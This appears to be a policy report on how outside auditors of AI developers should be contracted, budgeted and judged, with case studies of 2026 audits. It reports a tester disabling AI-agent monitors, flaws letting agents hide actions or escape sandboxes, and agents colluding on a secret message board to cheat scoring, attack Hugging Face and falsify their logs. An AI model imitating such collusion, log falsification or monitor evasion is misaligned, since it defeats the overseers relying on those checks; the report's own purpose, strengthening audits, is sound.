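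A slow answer to an access request can harm an audit as much as a refusal. A request that takes ten working days to answer would use up at least a third of Transluce's six-week pilot. The contract could treat requests as approved if the developer doesn't answer within three working days, except for requests involving a short list of highly sensitive systems. For those, it could extend the audit by a day for each day of delay.

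### Contact with staff

Employees can tell auditors about problems that appear in no document. Limits on contact make these problems much harder to find, even if managers choose in good faith which staff auditors may interview. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know that a monitor often fails. If the company picks 20 people at random for interviews, there is about an 18 per cent chance that they will include any of the ten. If it picks people who speak well about its safety work, the chance is probably lower.

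Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. It also can't publish information that depends on discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Employees' claims need checking because people can misunderstand a system or repeat a rumour. But OpenAI is a poor choice as the only judge of whether a damaging claim is true. The auditors could instead publish such a claim if two employees with direct knowledge confirmed it separately, or if the auditors found a record that supported it. They should also publish the company's reply.

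The contract needs a sentence protecting employees as much as it needs one giving the auditors access: "Any employee may speak to the auditors in private, and the developer will not ask who did so or punish anyone for it." It also needs a short guide to what staff may share. Without one, cautious employees will say nothing because they can't tell whether an honest answer would break the company's confidentiality rules.

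Messages between employees are another source of candid information. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the kinds of access auditors could have. If a company won't open all its channels, it could let the auditors read those used for safety incidents and monitoring, and give them a list of the rest so they know what they haven't seen.

### Devices and notes

During the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and issued them devices that never left the building. Anthropic also gives METR's team company laptops. These measures protect secrets, which developers have some reason to worry about. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at the organization earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

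A developer that supplies the auditors' laptops may be able to read their notes, see which files they open and work out what they suspect. Managers could then prepare explanations or fix one example of a problem before the auditors have measured how common it is. Auditors may also lose their evidence when they return the laptops, and might have to argue from memory if the developer later disputes a number in the draft report.

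The contract can require a folder for the auditors' notes that only they can open, on a machine that never leaves the company's building. The company's security staff could still record when someone copied a file, without reading the notes. The auditors should keep their access until they publish the final report, and the company should preserve the relevant logs and model versions for at least as long. If the auditors need their notes at their own office, a security employee who has no part in the work under review could first check the notes for secrets.

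### Redaction and publication

Developers have given outside auditors more freedom to publish over the past year, though not steadily. In a survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say over what appeared in its system cards. Outsiders who tested a model before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish those results. After the summer 2026 pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

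The main protection is a short, closed list of what the developer may remove. Anthropic's list is much narrower than the clause in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, which covers intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded auditor learns is non-public, so OpenAI could use that clause to ask Transluce to remove most of the evidence. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

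Even a narrow list can leave room for abuse. One of Anthropic's categories, legally privileged information, covers confidential advice from lawyers. A company that expects a lawsuit might ask its lawyers to run an incident investigation, then claim the findings are privileged. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which covers the new agreements, reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, citing 80 incidents of lost control. A contract could state that logs, dates and measurements do not become privileged just because someone sent them to a lawyer.

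The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is harder to justify. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceives its developers in every test and the released models do not, the public report will cover only the released models. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see it. But an internal model could still put customers and other companies at risk, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The clause could keep the model's name and design confidential while allowing Transluce to describe its behaviour.

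The contract should also set deadlines for publishing the findings. METR and Redwood Research published their summary 72 days after the summer pilot ended. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a security flaw before the developer has fixed it could help attackers. But without a deadline, a developer could hold back a report until its findings were too old to matter. The contract could give the developer ten working days to propose redactions and a longer fixed period, such as 60 days, to fix dangerous flaws. After that, the auditors could publish a version without the details an attacker would need.

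A developer that can decide whether to publish each report after the audit is finished can publish only the most flattering one. If three auditors work independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will miss it. Publishing only that auditor's report would give false assurance, and adding auditors would make this more likely. To prevent this, the developer and the auditors should each announce the audit before it starts and commit to publishing a conclusion whatever the auditors find.

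Charnock and colleagues want embedded auditors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, covering their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet dealt with. They would also require the company to publish a plan for adopting the recommendations and to report its progress. Regular reports seem more useful than a single long report at the end, because readers could see whether the company had acted on the previous report.

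### Ending the audit and escalating disputes

A developer that can end the agreement at any time has power over the auditors even if it never does so. Auditors may delay an awkward question until the end, or soften a finding to keep the work going. They also need the right to leave, since staying after the developer has refused essential access could make a weak audit look credible.

The contract should protect the work already done if the audit ends early. It could require 30 days' notice to end it, except after a serious security breach, and let the auditors publish their findings so far with a statement of who ended the audit and why. Both the confidentiality rules and the right to publish would continue to apply. If the developer accuses one auditor of a breach, it should be able to suspend that person's access without expelling the whole team.

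Transluce's agreement gives the most detail on how to resolve a dispute. Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which matters when the contact or an executive is responsible for the problem. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, though it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company.

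Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body (at Anthropic, this would be the Long-Term Benefit Trust). They also recommend that, eventually, especially serious concerns go to a government body if the company fails to act.

An escalation clause needs a time limit to be useful. If auditors find that agents can disable their own monitoring, waiting for the next board meeting could be dangerous. The contract could require an answer from the accountable employee within one working day and from the oversight body within three. It should also name the government agency that the auditors may contact without breaking their confidentiality agreement.

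### The dispute over employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi welcomed the assessments but said none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

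Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed around the start of October, made similar criticisms. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

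OpenAI disputes that it is retreating. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

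The critics are right about the agreements as they stood in November. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it got. It is much less certain that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. A company could reasonably start with small pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce plan deeper access in 2027. But the promise set no deadline, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has broken it.

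The dismissals are harder to judge. The three researchers said that OpenAI had punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

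OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct.

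Whichever side is right, OpenAI employees who want to talk to an assessor now have to consider that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information. That could make them more cautious, so written rules on staff contact matter more at OpenAI than at a company with no such dispute.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to what Altman described, but it is not the company's standard offer. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. The METR agreement is also new, and an auditor's right to publish is hard to judge until the auditor has produced findings that the company strongly wants to suppress.

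### What the law requires

Laws could give auditors some of the powers that they now have to negotiate for. So far, laws and proposals include little detail on how many auditors a developer needs or when they should work.

| Measure | Number of auditors | Timing | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | One third party | Not tied to a release | Annual |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | None set | None set | None set |
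| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | None set | None set | Left to the certifying organisations |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | None set | When the Commission decides that it needs an evaluation | None set |
| White House Accord | An external auditor | None reported | None reported |

SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. The annual compliance audit is a useful minimum, but a company could release three new models between audits.

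The two Californian bills deal mainly with those who check developers. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and would give certified developers some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. Enrolment could make auditors more accountable but would not require developers to hire one. SB 813 could create a strong incentive to seek certification, but developers might look for the most lenient organisation, much as the Gujarat plants chose their own auditors. Legislators amended both bills after introduction, so anyone planning an audit should check the current text.

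The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the information the Commission has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. But the article doesn't require any evaluations, so a model could go unexamined for years.

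In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the Accord, which ITPro quotes as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could probably satisfy that wording while giving assessors far less than employee-like access.

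US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. Such a programme would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which no contract described here does.

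## Comparing four audit designs on the same budget

An auditor with a fixed amount of staff time can spread it over every release, concentrate it on a few, or keep someone at the company. The four designs each use 48 reviewer-weeks a year, where a reviewer-week is one person working for one week.

| Design | How it uses the time |
|---|---|
| A | Four people for one week before each of twelve releases |
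| B | Four people for four weeks before each of three major releases |
| C | Four people on site for three weeks each quarter |
| D | One person on site all year |

Most pre-release testing looks like A. B gives each major model four weeks, the example used in the European code. The timing of C has a precedent in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR designed to cover whole companies and to repeat periodically, regardless of what they were releasing. D follows the nuclear industry's resident inspector model, but with only one person.

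The budget is small by the standards of late 2026. A team of six, the size CNA reported for METR's team at Anthropic, would use it up in eight weeks.

### Four chances multiplied together

An audit corrects a flaw only if four things happen. The flaw has to lie within the access the developer grants (access), the auditors have to find it (detection), the finding has to come while the developer can still change its decision (timing), and the developer has to act on it (response). The chance of a correction is the product of the four:

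*P* = access × detection × timing × response.

Take design A and a dangerous capability in a new model. If the four chances are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, then

*P* = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042,

or 4.2 per cent. The audits would correct about one such flaw in 24.

All the values in this comparison are invented to illustrate the method. Nobody has measured the four chances for a real audit of a frontier model. Readers can use the percentages to see which assumptions matter, but not to predict how well any audit will do.

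Increasing the reviewers in design A from four to eight would double the budget and, by the formula for several independent reviewers, might raise detection from 0.5 to 0.75, bringing the total to 6.3 per cent. Starting early enough to raise timing from 0.3 to 0.8 would bring the total to 11.2 per cent with no extra reviewer-weeks, provided the developer has a checkpoint ready. Auditors who started a week before release would reach only 8.4 per cent even if they found every flaw within their access.

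### A dangerous capability in a new model

The table assumes that the capability first appears in a major release and that the auditors spend their whole stay looking for flaws of this kind.

| Design | Access | Detection | Timing | Response | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.2% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 13.4% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.8% |
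| D | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.0% |

B does best because its team has longer to search and reports sooner. The on-site teams get better access because they can use internal versions of the model, but C's visits happen every quarter regardless of when models are released. If staff use a new model for two months before its release, a visit ends within that period about two-thirds of the time, and perhaps half of those visits end early enough to matter. D's resident is always there in time, but one person is unlikely to be an expert in all of biology, computer security and the behaviour of AI agents.

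Response is the same in every row, so it does not affect the ranking. A resident might raise it by asking about a fix every week until it is done. There is little evidence either way, although Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings from METR's first visit.

The ranking depends most on where dangerous capabilities first appear. B examines only three of the twelve releases. If these capabilities were equally likely to first appear in any of the twelve, B's chance would fall to a quarter of 13.4 per cent, or 3.4 per cent, and B would rank last. B beats C only if at least about two-thirds of dangerous capabilities first appear in major releases. That seems plausible for capabilities that come from a much larger training run, but less so for those that come from connecting a model to new tools.

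An auditor could also improve timing by examining training. For example, METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could reveal a problem well before there is a launch candidate.

### A lapse that begins between releases

Developers change their internal safeguards at any time of year. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates the filters in its monitoring system without measuring how this affects the share of misbehaviour the system catches. Suppose such an update stops the monitors from catching a dangerous kind of behaviour by internal agents, and serious harm follows four weeks later.

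| Design | Access | Detection | Timing | Response | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10.3% |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.6% |

For A, B and C, the timing value is roughly four weeks divided by the time between audits. C's auditors, for example, report every 13 weeks, so they have about a 0.3 chance of reporting within the four weeks. D gets a higher detection value than before because one person can more easily learn a company's monitoring system than several fields of science.

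B falls from first place to last and D rises from third to first, mainly because someone with only API access to a new model can learn almost nothing about the filters that monitor the company's own agents.

If A's four people spent their twelve weeks on site, with access of 0.7, their chance would rise to 22 per cent, which is better than D's. But D's resident sets up only once, while A's team might need extra set-up on each visit. If that took two of the five days, and every day were equally productive, detection would fall from 0.5 to 0.34 and the overall chance to 15 per cent, erasing A's advantage.

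The choice between C and D also depends on how quickly a lapse does harm. D does much better if harm takes four weeks, but C does better if it takes longer than about seven, because four people search better than one and have more time to arrive before the harm is done. The delay formula for returning auditors leads to a similar conclusion, that when flaws are hard to find, better searches help more than shorter gaps between audits.

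D also depends the most on one person's skill. If the resident's detection rate is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total falls to 8.8 per cent, below C's. METR's lone tester found several previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks, so 0.4 is not absurd, but that doesn't show how many the tester missed.

Auditors who work inside the company do not necessarily get good access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. If similar limits cut D's access from 0.7 to 0.2, its chance of correcting the lapse would drop to 5 per cent.

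### What the model leaves out

Multiplying the four chances is correct only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. People usually estimate them separately, which can give the wrong result when the steps depend on each other. Suppose half of all developers are cooperative, with a 0.7 chance of access and a 0.9 chance of response, and the other half are uncooperative, with chances of 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.4 and 0.7, as in the first example, but the overall chance of correction is 5.1 per cent instead of 4.2, because access and response tend to be good at the same companies. For the uncooperative half it is below 1 per cent, so an industry average could badly mislead someone auditing a difficult developer.

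Detection and timing may depend on each other in the opposite way, because auditors take longest to find and report subtle flaws. The model therefore probably overestimates the chance of correcting these flaws before a release.

The model counts only corrections, although an audit can also prevent flaws. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simple model in which a company complies with a rule if that costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught. A late finding can still embarrass a company, so the relevant chance here is access times detection, which is 0.49 for C and 0.28 for D. If proper monitoring costs $4 million and getting caught costs $10 million, the chance must exceed 0.4 for the company to comply. C would then deter a deliberate lapse and D would not, which reverses their order in the table, but neither would prevent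 an accidental lapse.

This argument assumes that the lapse still exists when the auditors arrive. A company that knows C's dates could restore its monitoring the week before. Under B, it could describe a major release as minor. Under A, it could announce the launch before testing starts, which would make a delay more expensive. The regular presence of D's resident is harder to prepare for, but staff may learn which systems the resident never opens.

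Auditors also respond to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the "paradox of penalties" in inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector who pays to check and a second party who may gain by cheating. A larger penalty makes cheating less attractive, so the inspector can check less often. In equilibrium, the cheating rate depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards, so the larger penalty does not reduce it. In laboratory experiments cited in the paper, inspectors did check less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. An auditor should therefore not cut visits just because a new law raises the fines.

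False alarms would count most against A because it involves more audits. If each audit has a 10 per cent chance of raising one, A produces an average of 1.2 a year and B 0.3. Managers who have delayed a launch because of a false alarm may be slower to act on the next warning, which would lower the response value.

Designs that use the same staff time can also differ in cost. Design A requires the developer to provide accounts, documents and comments twelve times, and the rough cost estimates for the lowest assurance level suggest that even a single engagement is expensive. Computing can add a lot. Charnock and colleagues estimate that the AI-assisted analysis in METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI cost roughly $400,000, which a count of reviewer-weeks would leave out.

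### What to do with a small budget

With 48 reviewer-weeks, design C with different dates is probably the best choice. Three of the four visits would begin about two months before a major release, once staff have started using the new model. The fourth would be unannounced, on a date the auditors choose in one of the long gaps between the others.

On each visit, the team would spend half its time on models and half on internal safeguards. By the formula for detection, halving the effort lowers the chance of finding a flaw from 0.7 to about 0.45, not to 0.35, because the first days of a search find the most. Moving the visits raises timing for a dangerous capability from 0.3 to 0.8:

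0.6 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15.

For the lapse, timing stays at about 0.3, since four visits still cover the same share of the year if they are at least four weeks apart:

0.7 × 0.45 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.07.

Starting B equally early would give an 18 per cent chance of correcting the capability but would still do almost nothing about the lapse. Giving up three percentage points on the capability to gain six on the lapse is worthwhile unless the auditor thinks dangerous capabilities are a much greater risk than lapses. If the developer refuses to let anyone on site, B with an early start is the best fallback. Both plans leave most minor releases unexamined, and the report should list those releases.

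Auditors can't check every safeguard in half a visit, so they have to choose which ones to check. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has a 0.8 chance of detecting a deficiency in any control inspected. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three annual audits. If the auditor instead picks the eight riskiest controls, and 70 per cent of deficiencies occur in them, the chance of catching it in one audit rises to 0.56 at no extra cost.

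The source concludes that the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. This is reasonable for a deficiency that lasts for years, but not for one that does harm within a month. How the auditor picks controls in later years also matters. An auditor who works through the list in order would inspect every control at least once in three years and catch about 83 per cent of lasting deficiencies, compared with 69 per cent for a fresh random choice each year. But the company could soon predict which controls the auditor would skip, so a better plan is to check the riskiest controls every time and choose the rest at random.

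### What to do with a large budget

A team of six working all year provides 288 reviewer-weeks, enough to combine the designs.

| Work | Reviewer-weeks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents on site all year | 144 | Catch short lapses and retest fixes |
| Six specialists for four weeks on each of three major releases, starting two months early | 72 | Put two people on each of three fields |
| Two people for one week on each of nine other releases | 18 | Check that a "minor" release really is minor |
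| Four people from a second organisation for three weeks, twice a year | 24 | Repeat some tests and examine what the residents have stopped looking at |
| Reserve | 30 | Investigate incidents and surprising results |

Some of the specialists could come from outside the residents' organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But evaluators with separate tasks do not check one another's work, so the budget in the table includes money for a second organisation to repeat some of the tests.

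Some of the money should go to automated checks, such as an alert when monitors can read a smaller share of agent activity than before. Gomez and colleagues describe continuous auditing as the option most sensitive to changes over time, but also the most technically demanding and least mature. It needs initial monitoring infrastructure and engineers to maintain it. A sensible first step is to automate two or three checks that the residents already do by hand, and have the residents test the alerts by planting harmless faults.

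If the three residents search independently, each with a 0.4 chance of finding the lapse, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.78, and the chance of a correction is 35 per cent. Perfect detection would raise the chance of a correction only to 44 per cent. The same three residents could reach 44 per cent if either access or response rose from 0.7 to 0.9. An auditor on this budget should therefore negotiate with the developer for the missing records, and for a deadline by which managers must act on findings, before hiring a fourth resident.

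## Judging finished audits: four cases

Someone reading a finished audit can't repair its design, but can use the design to judge how far to trust the conclusion. Eight questions cover most of what matters:

1. What claim did the auditors test?
2. What access did they have, and to which versions and records?
3. How many people did the work, and from how many organisations?
4. What criteria turned the evidence into a judgement, and who wrote them?
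5. When did the work take place, relative to the release, change or incident it concerns?
6. How often do auditors return?
7. Who could alter the text, and could the auditors disclose the alterations?
8. What could the auditors not examine, including any fixes the developer made later?

If auditors could not examine something, their conclusion should not cover it. If a report doesn't answer one of these questions, it is safer to assume the unfavourable answer. For instance, if the auditors don't mention retesting a flaw, the reader should treat it as unfixed. The answers are often in an appendix or a footnote.

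METR took part in all four of the audits below, which date from 2026 and examine what happens inside a company rather than a product on sale. The auditors had much deeper access than most pre-release testers get, so the weaknesses of these audits are probably worse in many ordinary ones.

### One person against Anthropic's monitoring

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. Anthropic had described many of these systems in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so Rein was in effect testing that report's claims. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and had staff answer his questions throughout.

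Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within a few days or weeks. He thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack.

These two judgements are consistent. Suppose monitors have a 0.2 chance of catching each attack, and a model makes ten independent attempts. The monitors will catch at least one attempt 89 per cent of the time, but on average eight attempts will succeed. Rein warned that an early attack could make later and larger ones easier, so the judgement that the monitoring "would catch a misaligned model" is only half of the finding.

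The exercise also put a person in the place of an AI model, which could exaggerate the danger. Rein disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) acknowledged in a later progress report that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming, and therefore thought that such attacks would be very hard for current models.

Rein supported this with two small tests of the models. In one, models sorted 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls into 16 good ones and 16 bad ones. The best model got 19 of 32 right (59 per cent), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A human specialist got about 90 per cent on 12 of the questions. The models were probably much worse than the specialist, but the comparison relies on one person and so few questions, and the answer key was also a human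 judgement.

Much of Rein's confidence in the monitoring depended on the models not knowing how it worked. His reassurance should therefore lapse if Anthropic trains a model on the relevant code, or if models get much better at planning attacks. His list of vulnerabilities also went out of date as Anthropic repaired them. By autumn, a reader could not rely on the reassurance or the list without another visit.

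The exercise could not establish how many flaws remained. Rein suspected at least 5 to 20 basic ones, an estimate that is useful as a warning but too imprecise to track progress. He was the only reviewer, so there was no second list to compare with his. His colleagues could not fully check his work either, because his 26-page report went to Anthropic and only some METR staff received a redacted copy.

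METR published a short account in March and more detailed findings in May, as part of its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated at the top of that report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic patched some of the vulnerabilities, one in less than a day. METR reported these patches but didn't describe a retest, so they count as unverified.

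### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), six weeks after the attack.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. They worked together to cheat the scoring program and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Some also falsified small parts of their own activity records.

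Extending the investigation from the planned two days to six greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but not how many of the agents using the message board took part or what the others were doing. When the investigators wrote in their drafts that such information was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice. It eventually supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

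More time also let them correct mistakes. They had thought a term that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

The investigators tested whether their collection of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check by sampling items from one set of records and looking for them in another. It fails only if both sets have the same gap. In this case, OpenAI copied the board's contents after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages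 but could not rule it out.

#### AI agents as investigators

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They used free credits worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. That total is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest assurance level. OpenAI also limited how fast the agents could work, and raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

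The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but admitted that they often had to defer to the agents.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol created another problem, because about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack also ran on it. A model that had cheated often in METR's pre-release tests was therefore helping to judge copies of itself. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They saw no evidence that it was lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

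These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The count of messages depends little on an AI model's judgement, but the descriptions of what the agents were thinking depend on it a lot. The estimate that about 7 per cent of transcripts contained falsified entries came from an automated search that had missed several known cases, so the true share is probably higher.

#### What the investigation left out

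The day before the two sides agreed on terms, METR published its view of what such an investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model. OpenAI had shut it down after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

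They could therefore describe what the agents did but not run experiments to find out why. For example, they could not test whether the main model would have stopped if its instructions had explicitly forbidden contact with other agents.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI itself said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they kept compromising its systems after 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded both, along with the origins of the behaviour, the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. METR could therefore reach a fairly strong conclusion about those few weeks but could not say whether the same thing might happen again.

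OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited METR to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

METR disclosed in a footnote that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its staff knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions. They stood by their substantive claims, but they had also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers therefore have reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone, which may be too gentle.

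### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, in a project separate from the incident investigation. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored, and another might have let coding agents escape their security restrictions, according to CNA. These findings matter because companies rely on monitoring to notice misbehaviour that their other controls fail to prevent.

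The public summary supports the conclusion that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps on 21 July, but it provides little evidence of how likely the monitors were to catch a real attack. A system with five known vulnerabilities may be safer than one with two if the five are hard to exploit or the auditors searched the second system less thoroughly. These reviews therefore don't justify ranking OpenAI below Anthropic. Both lasted about three weeks, but one person tested Anthropic's system, two tested OpenAI's, and the reviews had no common scoring method.

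The auditors could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, which makes their short public summary of the 61-page report harder to interpret than one with marked gaps. A reader cannot tell whether a topic is missing because it was unimportant, nobody examined it, or OpenAI removed it. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI says it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. This claim is unverified, and even if it is true, "affecting production safeguards" could exclude some of the flaws. The monitoring system also expanded during the review, which could have introduced flaws in parts the auditors never saw. The earlier investigation did not cover safeguards, so outsiders who read both reports had only OpenAI's word that its monitoring had improved.

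### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The last case concerns how much AI systems are speeding up AI research. Faster research may bring dangerous capabilities before a company has prepared for them, so Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published its conclusions on 5 November.

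METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration, with a best guess of about 80 per cent, to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

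thezvi quotes METR's description of its evidence. METR saw internal test scores, computing and staffing figures, surveys and data on research efficiency, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. The company also provided extensive help from two researchers whom METR considered its leading experts on measuring the acceleration. Their help made the study possible, but it also meant that the people who knew most about the company's own estimate helped METR to interpret the data.

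#### Strong and weak parts of the evidence

METR's best public evidence is Anthropic's version of a benchmark index that the research group Epoch AI uses to put many test scores on a single scale. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison.

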